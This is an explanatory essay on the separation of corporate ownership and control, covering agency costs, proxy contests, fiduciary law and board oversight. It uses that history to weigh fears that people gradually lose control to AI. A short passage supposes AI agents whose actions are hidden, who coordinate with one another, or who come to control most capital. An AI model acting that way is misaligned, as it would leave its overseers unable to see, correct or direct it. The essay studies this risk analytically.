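# The separation of ownership and control as a precedent for people losing control to AI

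## What is the separation of ownership and control, and why is it compared with handing decisions to AI?

Ownership and control are separated when a company's owners do not run it and its managers own little of it. Large American companies are usually in this position. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) reports that in most other countries a dominant shareholder tends to keep control. During the twentieth century, many observers feared that no one controlled salaried managers any longer, and lawmakers, courts and investors spent decades trying to restore control over them. People are now beginning to hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Those who doubt that this must end in a loss of control can point to the company as a precedent, because owners stopped running companies long ago and mostly did well out of it.

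### Shares, votes, directors and managers

A company sells shares to raise money. Each share entitles its holder to part of any profit the company pays out and, in most companies, to one vote. If the company fails, shareholders lose what they paid but owe its creditors nothing. They can sell their shares to anyone without asking the other holders. Once a year they elect a board of directors, who appoint the chief executive, set that person's pay and approve the largest decisions. The chief executive and the managers below run the business from day to day.

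Calling shareholders "owners" is imprecise. In law they own securities, not the company itself, and directors have the final say on most big decisions, as a *Harvard Business Review* article reposted by the Shareholder Forum (2012) explains. Someone with a thousandth of a car maker's shares has no right to any of its cars and cannot give orders to anyone in the factory, and her main power is her vote for directors.

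Adam Smith expected such companies to do badly. He wrote in the *Wealth of Nations* that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners managing their own, and so "negligence and profusion" must prevail. (Edwin Cannan's *Editor's Introduction* shows that Smith added the whole section in the third edition, at the end of 1784, though economists usually date the remark to 1776.) His evidence was the record of the chartered trading companies. The South Sea Company, which had a capital of more than £33 million and an immense number of proprietors, reportedly did well out of only one of its ten trading voyages to the Spanish West Indies. It also lost more than £237,000 on whaling, which it took up in 1724. Smith thought the company's own agents were probably the main cause of the trading losses, and noted that some of them were said to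 have made great fortunes in a single year. The Hudson's Bay Company did much better, which he attributed partly to its having few proprietors, who could be nearly as watchful as partners.

So Smith thought the number of owners mattered, as well as the fact that they delegated. He observed that most proprietors of a large company seldom claimed to understand its business and simply took their dividend. A sensible person in their place would do the same, though his remark sounds like a reproach.

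### Why scattered shareholders stay passive

Suppose the managers of a large company are about to waste $100 million on a new headquarters. If the company is worth $50 billion, even a shareholder with a $5 million stake owns only 0.01 percent of it and would gain $10,000 by stopping them.

To stop the managers against the board's wishes, she would have to run a proxy contest, nominating her own candidates for the board and asking other shareholders to vote for them. Diligent, a firm that sells software and data to company boards, puts the challenger's average cost at $1.6 million in 2024 and about $1.8 million in 2025. Challengers who won at least one seat in 2025 spent nearly $5 million on average. The company uses its own money to oppose her, so as a shareholder she also bears part of that cost.

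The condition for a fight to pay is simple. Let *s* be her fraction of the shares, *W* the waste, *p* the chance that the contest prevents it and *C* the cost. She gains only if

*s* × *p* × *W* > *C*.

The shareholder owns 0.01 percent of the company. If she spends $1.8 million and is certain to win, she needs to own 1.8 percent to break even, or 3.6 percent if her odds are even. If she spends $5 million, as winners do, she needs 5 percent even if she is certain to win.

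Ten thousand shareholders like her would own the whole company, and together they could afford the contest many times over. But whoever pays for it gets only one ten-thousandth of the benefit, and the others get the rest for nothing, so each does best to wait for somebody else to pay. Voting costs almost nothing, but a small holder's vote has a trivial effect on the result, as Ma and Shleifer note. Spending an evening reading the company's documents before voting is therefore hardly worthwhile. Selling the shares is easier still, but it leaves the buyer with the same problem. Economists call ownership dispersed when shares are spread among so many holders that none has much reason or power to supervise the managers.

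Contests are correspondingly rare. By June 1, 2026, only one had gone to a vote that year among companies worth $250 million or more, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026). Six more ended in settlements, five of which gave the challenger at least one board seat, so the count of votes somewhat understates the pressure on boards. The arithmetic also holds only while every stake is small, and it is quite different for someone who owns 5 percent or is willing to buy that much.

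### Principals, agents and agency cost

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, turned Smith's complaint into a piece of economics that reaches well beyond companies. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service for them, and hand over some authority to decide. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Closing the gap entirely is generally impossible without spending something. Agency cost is the sum of three things:

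1. monitoring costs, which the principal incurs in watching and restraining the agent, whether by inspection, budget limits, pay schemes or operating rules;
2. bonding costs, which the agent incurs to assure the principal of good conduct, or to guarantee compensation for bad conduct;
3. the residual loss, which is the money value of the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

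Some waste is therefore worth tolerating. Shareholders who spend $3 million on auditors to prevent $2 million of waste end up $1 million poorer. So Jensen and Meckling hold that an arrangement can be efficient even if the manager falls short of the greatest possible value for the firm. A fair test of whether managers were brought back into line compares the actual arrangement with the best one anyone could have set up, because a perfectly loyal agent was never available.

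Their central case is an owner-manager who sells part of his firm. Suppose a man owns all of a company worth $100 million and would like a $1 million refit of his office. The refit would add nothing to the business, and he values it at $300,000. As sole owner he would bear the full $1 million, so he goes without. He then sells 90 percent of the shares and stays on as manager. The refit would still take $1 million off the company's value, but his share of the loss would now be only $100,000, so he orders it. He gains $200,000 and the outside shareholders lose $900,000, a net loss of $700,000. In general, a manager who keeps a fraction α of the shares pays α dollars for every dollar of company money he spends on himself, so he keeps spending until the last dollar is worth only α dollars to him.

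Jensen and Meckling then prove that the seller bears the whole fall in value. Buyers who foresee the refit will pay 90 percent of $99 million for 90 percent of the shares, which is $89.1 million instead of $90 million. The seller's remaining tenth of the company is worth $9.9 million, so his total wealth is $99 million. Even counting the pleasure of the new office, he is $700,000 worse off than if he could have made a believable promise to keep the old one. He would therefore gain from giving any assurance that convinces the buyers and costs him less than $700,000, which is called bonding.

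The proof assumes that buyers correctly predict managers' conduct when they buy their shares. It also assumes that the firm makes a single decision about production and finance, and that outside shares carry no votes. If managers' conduct worsens years later in a way that nobody allowed for in the price, whoever holds the shares then bears the loss. Agency drift, a lasting movement of an agent's conduct away from the principal's interests, can cause shareholders this kind of unexpected loss.

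### Four kinds of managerial failing

An office refit is a mild example of what economists and lawyers have complained about in managers since Adam Smith. Ma and Shleifer sort these complaints into four kinds.

Smith worried that managers would put in too little effort. A manager who receives little of the gain from hard work will do less of it. Jensen and Meckling built their model on perquisites, but they thought effort probably mattered more, because a manager with a small stake may pass up a profitable venture to avoid the trouble of learning a new technology.

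Perquisites are comforts and marks of prestige that managers enjoy and shareholders pay for. Jensen and Meckling's examples include office furnishings, charitable gifts, supplies bought from friends and a bigger computer than the work requires.

Empire building means growing a company beyond the point that serves its shareholders. Managers buy other companies or build new plants because running a larger company brings them power, fame and usually higher pay. Empire building is harder to spot than a lavish office because a bad acquisition can look like a bold one when the board approves it.

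Self-dealing occurs when the people who control a company divert its assets or profits to themselves. It includes plain theft and subtler methods, such as a manager having the company buy goods at an inflated price from a firm he owns. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means feared self-dealing most. Their 1932 book was the first to document the separation of ownership and control systematically.

The differences matter because a remedy for one failing may do nothing about another. Suppose a manager personally gains *b* from each dollar that the company loses. If nobody is watching, he goes ahead whenever *b* is greater than his stake α. Ma and Shleifer suppose that a dollar of needless investment or perquisites may bring a manager only a few cents' worth of pleasure or prestige. If it brings three cents, a manager with 5 percent of the shares would refuse, but one with 1 percent would go ahead. Top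 managers who are neither founders nor heirs often own no more than a percent or two, so a moderately larger stake could prevent much of this waste. With self-dealing, *b* is a full dollar, so even a manager who owned half the company would make fifty cents on every dollar he took. Ma and Shleifer conclude that financial incentives can restrain perquisites and wasteful growth, but that self-dealing calls for legal restraints.

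### From managers to AI

This reasoning also applies outside business. Jensen and Meckling found agency problems in universities, unions and government bureaus. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the same economics, together with the common law of agency, to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Someone who lets such a system handle her purchases has delegated authority to decide, and may not be able to tell how well the system has used it. The comparison is inexact because Jensen and Meckling defined agency as a contract between persons, each with interests of their own. People disagree about, among other things, whether an AI system is enough like the person given authority in that contract.

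The larger worry is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people across whole societies lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI takes over their roles. Its proponents think this could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an open seizure of power, and that the loss could be permanent.

The comparison with the shareholder, who kept her title and her vote while other people acquired the knowledge and made the decisions, can also be reassuring. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson made the sceptical case against an earlier version of the worry, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Hanson argues that an AI system which uses real resources is an agent like any other. Agents can earn agency rents, the extra gain they keep because the principal, the person they act for, cannot fully see or replace what they do. Principals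 also get less than they hoped for. Hanson thinks it plausible that both the rents and the principal's shortfall grow roughly in line with the activity itself. If an arrangement produces 100 and loses 10 to agency problems, one that produces 200 should lose about 20, leaving the principal with 180 instead of 90. She would end up worse off than before only if the loss rose from 10 to more than 110, and Hanson knows of nothing in the research on agency that suggests it would. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest rents. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better by choosing stupid ministers.

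Hanson's argument is good on intelligence but weaker on other factors. The proportional scaling is a conjecture. His list of what makes agency harder includes agents whose actions are hidden and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, and AI systems might fit either description. He also sets aside, as a separate and familiar concern, the possibility of AI systems earning, saving and eventually controlling most capital, which is close to the economic side of gradual disempowerment.

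Unlike the models, the history of the company provides a large real-world case, which ran for a century. Ma and Shleifer, who are not writing about AI, observe that despite Smith's pessimism, investors have usually got their money back, often with a handsome return. They judge that law and market discipline together have reduced the problem in the United States, though they say some of it remains, including manipulated earnings and short-sighted decisions. A sceptic could add that nobody designed the remedies in advance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, asks why people could not likewise deal with the problems it predicts as they emerge. It also suggests that handing decisions to AI that reliably does what people intend might even increase their effective control.

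The precedent supports the sceptic only if managers' drift from shareholders' interests was corrected, and if that correction did not depend on managers being human. Shareholders may have prospered for other reasons, such as economic growth, while managers went on taking more than they needed to do the job. The correctives (the rules, institutions and markets that pull managers back towards shareholders' interests) may also have worked because managers are people, who want money, value their reputations and can go to prison.

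## Had shareholders really lost control of large companies?

The belief that shareholders had lost control to managers rests largely on one list of companies, which the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means used in their 1932 book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. Means had already published the figures and explained how he reached them in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931).

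Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929: 42 railways, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies. Together they had $81.2 billion of assets, nearly half the total for all non-financial companies. He asked who had the actual power to choose each company's board, or a majority of it, and sorted the answers into five types.

1. Almost complete ownership: one person or a small group owned at least 80 percent of the shares. Henry Ford and his family owned all of the Ford Motor Company.
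2. Majority control: a person or small group owned more than half.
3. Control through a legal device: a group with little of the capital commanded the votes through some legal arrangement.
4. Minority control: a shareholder with less than half the shares could attract enough votes from the others to win elections.
5. Management control: no shareholder owned enough to dominate, which left the managers to choose the board.

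The most important legal device was the pyramid. Someone who owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of company B, which owns just over half of company C, controls C with about an eighth of its capital. Each further layer halves the stake again. The Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major railways, with more than $2 billion of assets, on an investment of less than $20 million. Other groups gave themselves shares with extra votes. At Cities Service, a utility company, $1 million of special preferred shares carried 27 percent of the votes. Because hundreds of thousands of small investors held the other votes, 27 percent was enough to control about $1 billion of assets.

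| Type of control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their assets |
|---|---|---|
| Management control | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | 23% | 14% |
| Majority control | 5% | 2% |
| Almost complete ownership | 6% | 4% |
| In receivership | 1% | negligible |

The Pennsylvania Railroad was the clearest case of management control. Its largest shareholder, a savings and loan association for the railroad's employees, held 0.34 percent of the stock, and the 20 largest shareholders together held 2.7 percent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 percent.

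Most companies were harder to place. Means drew the line between minority and management control at roughly 20 percent of the votes, but he had reasonably reliable information for only about two-thirds of the companies. For the others he relied on newspaper reports and sometimes on what people on Wall Street generally believed. He admitted that many of his classifications were "careful guesses". He later checked his work on the railways against a congressional inquiry that had traced shares through brokers to their real owners, and found almost no mistakes. He had no such check for the industrial companies, which made up more than half the list.

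Cheffins and Bank (2009) re-examined the classification in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* Of the roughly 88 companies in the management group, only 21 clearly had no shareholder with 20 percent. For the others, Means either presumed that managers were in charge or found that the main shareholder was another company whose own managers controlled it. His 44 percent figure therefore partly reflects how little outsiders could find out about a company's shareholders before 1935, when new rules forced companies to disclose large holdings.

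### How managers chose their own supervisors

Means's account of elections has held up better than his percentages. A shareholder could ignore the annual election, attend the meeting and vote, or sign a proxy form, which let a committee chosen by the current managers vote on her behalf. Attending was pointless for small shareholders, so in practice they either didn't vote or gave their votes to the committee. The committee used these votes to elect the directors, who were supposed to supervise the managers. The only similar body Means could find was the Catholic Church, in which the pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next pope.

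Even a very rich shareholder could struggle to remove a company's chairman. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana and had substantially controlled it for years. When he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers and wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense. Stewart had the whole board behind him and sought the votes of 16,000 employees who owned shares. During the fight the company declared a 50 percent stock dividend, which gave shareholders extra shares and may have made them more favourable to its managers. In March 1929 Rockefeller won with 65 percent of the votes cast, and Stewart left.

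Means doubted that anyone with less money and prestige could have kept control with 15 percent of the shares. But shareholders could still sometimes remove managers. In the same year, a minority group ousted the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, whom critics accused of trying to make customers vegetarian.

Wall Street firms and the New York Stock Exchange sold shares to the public under the slogan "shareholder democracy". *The Shareholder Democracy Lie* (Gramitto Ricci, Greenwood and Sautter, 2025) argues that the proxy system, which was supposed to give small investors a voice, made it easier for managers to keep control.

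### Larger claims about managers

Berle and Merrick Dodd, a professor at Harvard Law School, disagreed about whom managers should serve if shareholders no longer controlled companies. Berle argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1931 that managers should use their powers only for the benefit of all the shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. In his reply the next year, Dodd said he too wanted to stop managers from pocketing profits, but he thought it undesirable to insist that companies existed only to enrich shareholders. He pointed to executives at General Electric who accepted responsibilities to employees and the public as well as to shareholders.

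Berle answered that the law should not give up the shareholder rule without "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". He objected to leaving managers with broad duties that nobody could enforce. Berle and Means end their book hoping that large companies will come to serve the whole community, although people often remember Berle as the champion of shareholders and Dodd as the champion of the public. By 1954 Berle accepted that the law had moved to Dodd's position.

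Means had economic reasons for a similar hope. Bratton, a legal scholar, describes a chapter in which Means blamed large companies' inflexible prices for prolonging the Depression. The book only alludes to this chapter, which explains how the two men thought "neutral technocrats" in those companies could make the economy work better.

This disagreement affects what counts as agency drift. The usual tests treat shareholders as the principal, so a benefit to anyone else counts as a loss unless shareholders eventually profit from it. By that standard, a manager who raises wages beyond what the business needs has taken money from shareholders, though Dodd might have called it good management.

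James Burnham, a former Trotskyist, made a far bolder prediction in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). He thought production had become too complicated for capitalists to direct, so they had to employ managers who understood it. In his view, these managers already had control in practice and would eventually take the property too, by putting industry under state ownership. His managerial class included executives, engineers who supervised production and government administrators. He saw it rising in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and, less completely, Franklin Roosevelt's United States. Burnham expected Germany to win the war and state-run industry to outperform private firms. He was wrong about both, and American managers never took the property from its owners.

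The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought power lay lower in the organisation. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he used the term "technostructure" for everyone whose specialised knowledge goes into a company's decisions, from senior executives to engineers and marketing staff. A chief executive can hardly overrule a decision that dozens of specialists have prepared, and a shareholder has even less chance. Galbraith thought the technostructure wanted enough profit to keep shareholders and lenders from interfering, and beyond that mainly wanted growth. If he was right, companies under management control should earn adequate profits but invest too much. Economists could look for this pattern, whereas Burnham's theory is hard to test before the revolution he predicted arrives.

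### Had the large shareholders disappeared?

Historians have disputed when ownership and control separated. Leslie Hannah argued in 2007 that London had largely separated them in 1900, while rich families still dominated American business. His evidence included the fact that few American companies had listed shares, with only 123 on the New York Stock Exchange.

Cheffins and Bank reply that the New York exchange was unusually selective about what it listed. Counting unlisted shares, 296 companies had shares traded there, and 682 had shares traded on exchanges across the country. They also cite the economist Edward Herman, who examined 40 of the largest American companies of the time. Only five, none of them railways, had a majority shareholder. Hannah is right, as Cheffins and Bank concede, that separation was not yet the norm in 1900, but the change was already under way. The number of shareholders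 in 75 large companies almost tripled, from 141,000 in 1901 to 415,000 in 1913.

Even with better data, it remained unclear how far ownership and control of large companies had separated by the 1930s. The Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress and the president had set up to investigate concentrated economic power, obtained the holdings of the 20 largest shareholders in each of the 200 largest non-financial companies for 1938. It found that only 61 of the companies, or 31 percent, had no centre of control. Families controlled 77, other companies controlled 56, and families and companies jointly controlled the remaining six.

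The economist Robert Gordon reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data in 1945. He removed 24 companies that other companies owned or controlled, which left 176. The committee had found a dominant group in 118 of those. But in 60 of the 118, the group held less than 30 percent of the shares, and in 33 of those 60 it consisted of two or more families or companies. Gordon doubted that several families with a combined quarter of the shares would act as one owner. He judged that probably fewer than a third of the companies had a small, compact group that controlled them through its own shares.

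Later researchers had the same trouble deciding what counted as control. Robert Larner looked for holdings of at least 10 percent and found that 85 percent of the 200 largest non-financial companies in 1963 had no controlling owner. Jean-Marie Chevalier, who generally required only 5 percent and a seat on the board, classed just 40 percent of the 200 largest manufacturers in 1965 as controlled by their managers. Cheffins and Bank suspect that the studies sceptical of management control would mostly have found it if they had used a 10 percent test.

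The cut-off cannot explain the whole difference, because Herman also used 5 percent and found management control in 83 percent of the largest companies in 1974. The choice of companies may explain part of it, since Chevalier looked only at manufacturers, and Means had found the separation furthest advanced in railways and utilities. Classifying companies also takes judgement, because a shareholder with 6 percent may strongly challenge the chief executive or never contact him.

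Clifford Holderness, Randall Kroszner and Dennis Sheehan compared how much of their own companies directors and officers owned in 1935 and in 1995. The average stake rose from 13 percent to 21 percent, which counts against the view that managers steadily lost their financial interest in the business. The three economists thought that calmer markets and better ways to hedge had made it less risky for managers to hold large stakes.

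But an average across companies gives a small family firm the same weight as General Motors. The 1995 sample contained 4,202 companies, and in the largest 420, directors and officers together owned only 1.5 percent. So the description in Berle and Means's book fit the typical giant company, which was the book's subject, but not the typical listed company. Cheffins and Bank similarly conclude that separation was never complete but remains a sound starting point for studying the largest American companies.

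### Did shareholders lose money by it?

Shareholders can lose control of a company without being worse off. George Stigler and Claire Friedland, economists at the University of Chicago, pointed out in 1983 that readers of Berle and Means had accepted the book's thesis for decades without much testing. They used data from around the time the book was published to compare companies under management control with companies that had a controlling owner, and found no significant difference in executive pay or profits.

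Their result is valuable because the data predate most of the correctives that could have restrained managers. If managers had been freely enriching themselves, we would expect to see some sign of it in pay or profits.

One reason for caution is that these attempts to refute Berle and Means rely on the same guesswork about who controlled each company that weakens their headline figure. If a third of the companies in each group were misclassified, a true gap of 3 percentage points in profit rates would appear as a gap of only 1 point, which is easy to miss in a small sample.

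The other is that companies with a controlling owner may be a poor standard of good behaviour. The head of a pyramid could divert profits from the other investors just as a manager could. Klein (2007), in *Berle and Means Were Partly Right*, summarises Kenneth Lipartito and Yumiko Morii's argument that Berle and Means were mainly concerned with entrenched power, whether managers or families held it. If owner-controlled and manager-controlled companies were losing similar amounts to the people in charge, comparing them would show no difference.

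In 1985 Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn offered a more general reason to expect no difference, arguing that ownership adapts to circumstances. A large stake gives its holder a reason to watch the managers, but it also ties up a lot of money in one business, and a large stake in a very large company may cost more than anyone has. Close watching is most valuable where profits are unstable and outsiders cannot easily tell bad management from bad luck. It is less valuable in a regulated utility, where the regulator limits what managers can do. Owners of newspapers and sports teams may want control for pleasure.

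If investors weigh the costs and benefits of concentrated ownership sensibly, shares will be concentrated where close supervision is worth the cost and dispersed elsewhere. Each company will then have roughly the ownership that suits it, so profits should not generally be related to how concentrated ownership is.

Demsetz and Lehn tested this on 511 American companies, using ownership data for 1980. On average, the five largest shareholders owned 24.8 percent of a company and the 20 largest owned 37.7 percent. The concentration of ownership varied with company size, instability of profits, regulation and type of industry, largely in line with the theory. They found no significant link between concentration and accounting profits.

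This suggests that any agency costs dispersed shareholders may still have had were worth bearing for the capital and shared risk that came with dispersed ownership, much as Jensen and Meckling tolerate some waste. The theory also assumes that ownership can adjust, but an investor who spots a very large, badly run company may be unable to raise the money to buy a large stake, as Means observed of General Motors.

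The study's date limits what we can infer from it about the 1930s. By 1980, companies had been subject to federal securities laws for more than four decades, and takeovers had become a familiar threat. Finding no penalty for dispersed ownership at that point could equally mean that managers had never strayed far from shareholders' interests, or that they had strayed and the laws and the threat of takeover had brought them back.

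### How much was there to correct?

Agency drift is a change over time, so measuring it requires comparing how a company's managers behaved when a few owners watched them with how its managers behaved after the shares were spread among many holders. None of these studies makes that comparison. Gordon, Larner and the others measured who could choose the board, and Stigler and Friedland compared different companies in one period. The rise in managers' average holdings is measured only from 1935, after the dispersal of the 1920s.

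The evidence therefore supports the view that shareholders lost much of their power in the biggest companies, but it is much less certain that they lost money. By 1929 managers in many of these companies could expect to pick their own directors unless a very rich shareholder, such as Rockefeller, objected. Agency costs certainly existed, but nobody has shown that they were large and growing across American business as a whole. Ma and Shleifer suggest that the extraordinary performance of the American economy after the war may have made the book's pessimism seem less justified. But a booming economy can also hide a lot of waste, so postwar growth is weak evidence either way.

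If managers drifted only a little from shareholders' interests, their later good behaviour is weak evidence that AI systems could be corrected after drifting a long way. It might instead suggest that giving up control is less harmful than people fear, but that depends on what kept managers close to shareholders' interests when shareholders could barely supervise them. It might have been competition for customers, professional pride, or the wish to keep a good name among other businessmen.

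The strongest case for a serious problem is self-dealing. Berle and Means gave many examples of insiders diverting profits to themselves. Comparing the average profits of two groups of companies could easily miss such cases, which might also occur in both groups. Berle and Means wanted stronger legal protection for investors, and self-dealing was a known abuse for the law to correct.

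## How far did law and boards of directors hold managers to account?

People were already complaining loudly in the 1920s about company insiders enriching themselves. William Ripley, a Harvard economist to whom Berle and Means acknowledged a debt, warned President Coolidge of "honey-fugling, hornswoggling, and skullduggery". Berle and Means did not expect markets to stop this. They briefly considered whether the need to raise more money from investors would keep insiders honest, but thought it would not be enough. Berle and Means concluded, as Ma and Shleifer recount, that the law was "the only enforceable safeguard which a security owner really has".

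### Why owning shares does not deter theft

A moderately larger shareholding can stop a manager from wasting the company's money, but it does little to deter him from stealing it. Suppose a chief executive secretly owns some land and can get the company to pay $10 million too much for it. He gains $10 million and loses only $100,000 on his shares if he owns 1 percent of the company, or $500,000 if he owns 5 percent.

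The law can add a cost that does not depend on his shareholding. If he owns a fraction α of the shares, takes *D* dollars and has a probability *q* of getting caught, a total penalty *P* deters him only if

*q* × *P* > (1 − α) × *D*.

If a manager owns 1 percent of the shares, can take $10 million from the company and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $39.6 million to deter him. Making him return the $10 million is far from enough. The law has to make theft easier to detect, punish it with much more than repayment, or both.

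### Duties, disclosure and lawsuits

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, which are the legal obligations of people who look after the interests of others. The duty of loyalty forbids them from putting their own interests ahead of the company's. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay reasonable attention. Most of these rules come from the state where a company is incorporated, which is Delaware for many of the largest American companies.

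Courts enforce the duty of loyalty much more strictly than the duty of care. If directors with no personal interest in a decision inform themselves and act in good faith, judges apply the "business judgment rule" and don't second-guess the decision, even if it turns out badly. If a director or controlling shareholder stands on both sides of a deal, a court may require proof that the price and the bargaining were fair, a test called "entire fairness". Since 1986 Delaware has also let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not of the duty of loyalty.

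Courts would apply the strict test to the land sale and the lenient one to a needless factory. The leniency has a good reason. A judge looking at a failed factory years later cannot easily tell negligence from bad luck, and directors who had to pay for every failure would refuse sensible risks. But it means that shareholders get little help from the courts against waste. Michael Jensen, who had helped to create the theory of agency costs, called the legal and regulatory system "far too blunt an instrument" for dealing with waste in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (Jensen, 1993).

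The duty of loyalty does little for shareholders who never learn that a manager has broken it. Congress passed two laws to make companies disclose more. The Securities Act of 1933 required a company offering new securities to the public to first publish a detailed account of its business, its finances and the people who ran it, and let buyers sue over false statements or important omissions. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and required listed companies to report regularly. It also made directors, officers and holders of more than 10 percent of a company's shares report their trading in them, and let the company recover any profit they made by buying and selling within six months.

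Neither law banned the land sale. But under these laws and the SEC's later rules, a chief executive who wanted to make such a sale had to either disclose his interest or commit fraud by hiding it. In the calculation, disclosure raises *q* and fraud charges raise *P*. Berle later claimed some credit for these laws, although the 1932 book does not mention them directly and Ma and Shleifer are unsure how much the book influenced Congress.

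Someone still has to enforce the law in court. The SEC can do so, and so can shareholders, but a small shareholder who sues alone, like one who starts a proxy contest, pays all the costs and gets only a small part of the benefit. American law addresses this by letting one shareholder sue for everybody. In a derivative suit she sues on the company's behalf, and the company receives any damages. In a class action she represents all the investors who suffered the same harm, such as those who overpaid for shares because of false accounts. Her lawyers usually work for a share of the proceeds. If a derivative suit recovers $100 million, a shareholder with 0.01 percent of the company gains at most $10,000, while lawyers who receive a fifth of the money earn $20 million.

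This gives lawyers a strong reason to pursue dishonest managers, but the lawyers are agents too. They may accept a low settlement to avoid a risky trial, or sue over an innocent mistake because the company will pay to end the suit. In a class action the company or its insurer usually pays, so most of the money comes from other shareholders instead of the managers who lied. Jensen complained that unexpected falls in the share price often set off these suits, and that fear of them encouraged directors to focus more on limiting their own risks than on increasing the company's value.

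### Did the law reduce self-dealing?

Ma and Shleifer think the law largely held managers to account in the United States, and they credit both the securities laws and fiduciary duty. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing countries. In many companies abroad, some shares carry more votes than others, and investors pay extra for the shares with more votes. A large premium suggests that whoever controls the company can take a lot from it at other shareholders' expense, and premiums are higher in countries where the law protects investors poorly.

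Countries with weak investor protection differ from the United States in many other ways, though, and these comparisons do not measure how much American insiders took before and after 1934. Ma and Shleifer argue that dispersed ownership cannot last where insiders regularly rob small shareholders, but shares in the largest American companies were already widely dispersed by 1929, before the two federal acts. Either state courts and stock exchanges were protecting investors better than Berle and Means thought, or investors in the 1920s had not understood the risk. The law as a whole probably mattered a great deal, but we can't say how much the federal acts added.

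### Separating those who propose from those who approve

Since courts mostly stay out of ordinary business decisions, the job of preventing waste falls to directors. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, offered the standard explanation of how they could do it. They divide a decision into four steps:

1. initiation, in which someone proposes how to use the company's resources;
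2. ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals to carry out;
3. implementation, in which someone carries them out;
4. monitoring, in which someone measures the results and sets the rewards.

Suppose the head of a car maker's truck division proposes a $500 million factory. The board approves it, the division builds it, and three years later the board compares the factory's profits with the forecast when deciding pay and promotions. Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and monitoring "decision control". If managers bear little of the cost of their mistakes, different people should do the two jobs. The head of the division can still approve her subordinates' proposals, provided nobody has sole charge of both jobs for the same decision. Accountants similarly advise that the person who bills customers should not also record their payments.

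A drawback of having different people make and approve proposals is that those who approve them usually know less about them. In a small business, one or two people may have nearly all the relevant knowledge, so it makes sense for them to both make and approve proposals, and to own the business so that they bear the losses from their own mistakes. In a large company, the knowledge is spread among many people, and there are too many shareholders to approve proposals themselves, so they delegate approval to a board.

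Fama and Jensen found the same arrangement in large law and accounting partnerships, in mutual insurers and mutual savings banks, which their customers own, and in non-profit organisations. All have some kind of board that can hire, dismiss and pay the top managers. Organisations that serve customers badly or expensively tend to disappear, so Fama and Jensen inferred from the arrangement's survival that separating the two jobs helps to control agency costs.

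Fama and Jensen expected a company's board to include several of its own managers, who know the business and can report on one another, and outsiders to settle disagreements and set executive pay. Outside directors received too little from the company for the money to motivate them. But most were senior managers elsewhere, and their careers would suffer if a company they supervised did so badly that a hostile bidder took it over. Fama and Jensen saw such a takeover as the last resort when the board had failed.

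The argument from survival is weaker than it appears. If every large company has a similar board, poor supervision will not put any of them at a disadvantage. A company with loyal customers and few rivals can also waste money for decades before it is in danger. And concern for their reputations might discourage directors from challenging managers, because chief executives who choose their own directors may prefer people known for not causing trouble.

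### What boards did in practice

In his 1971 book *Directors: Myth and Reality*, Myles Mace found that outside directors were passive, ineffectual and controlled by managers. One chief executive told him that he first chose the new director himself, then discussed the choice informally with the three board members who officially made the nomination. Nearly two decades later, Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver still thought directors were more often "pawns" than "potentates", and 55 percent of the directors they surveyed said the chief executive was heavily involved in finding candidates. Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, cites both books.

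By 1993 Jensen had become much more critical of boards than he had been in his work with Fama. He argued that boards rarely acted until a crisis came from outside, whether a takeover threat, a collapse in sales or trouble with the government. His worst example was General Motors (GM), whose board removed the chief executive only in 1992, after the company had reported losses of $6.5 billion for the previous two years.

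Jensen thought most of the damage had come earlier. Between 1980 and 1990, GM spent $67.2 billion on research and on investment beyond the depreciation of its existing plant. That was about three times the combined value of Toyota and Honda in 1985, which was $21.5 billion. At the end of 1990, GM's shares were worth $26.2 billion. Jensen compared the spending with putting the same money in a hypothetical account paying 10 percent a year. He estimated that GM had lost $100.7 billion by comparison, even assuming it would have been worthless by 1990 without the spending.

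IBM's board similarly waited to replace the chief executive until the company had lost $2.8 billion in 1991 and more in 1992, and its shares had fallen by almost 65 percent.

Jensen blamed bad rules and habits more than bad people. The chief executive usually chaired the board, set its agenda and decided what information it received. Directors owned few shares, and many boards were too large for frank discussion. Directors were also too polite. John Hanley, a retired head of the chemical company Monsanto, agreed to join a board if he could first meet the company's lawyer and outside accountants. At the first dinner, the chief executive joked that Hanley seemed unsure whether he was there to be a director or to run the company, and Hanley resigned after a year.

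These are serious defects in the arrangement Fama and Jensen described. GM's directors had the formal right to reject any large project, but they had to judge it using information from the people who wanted to build it.

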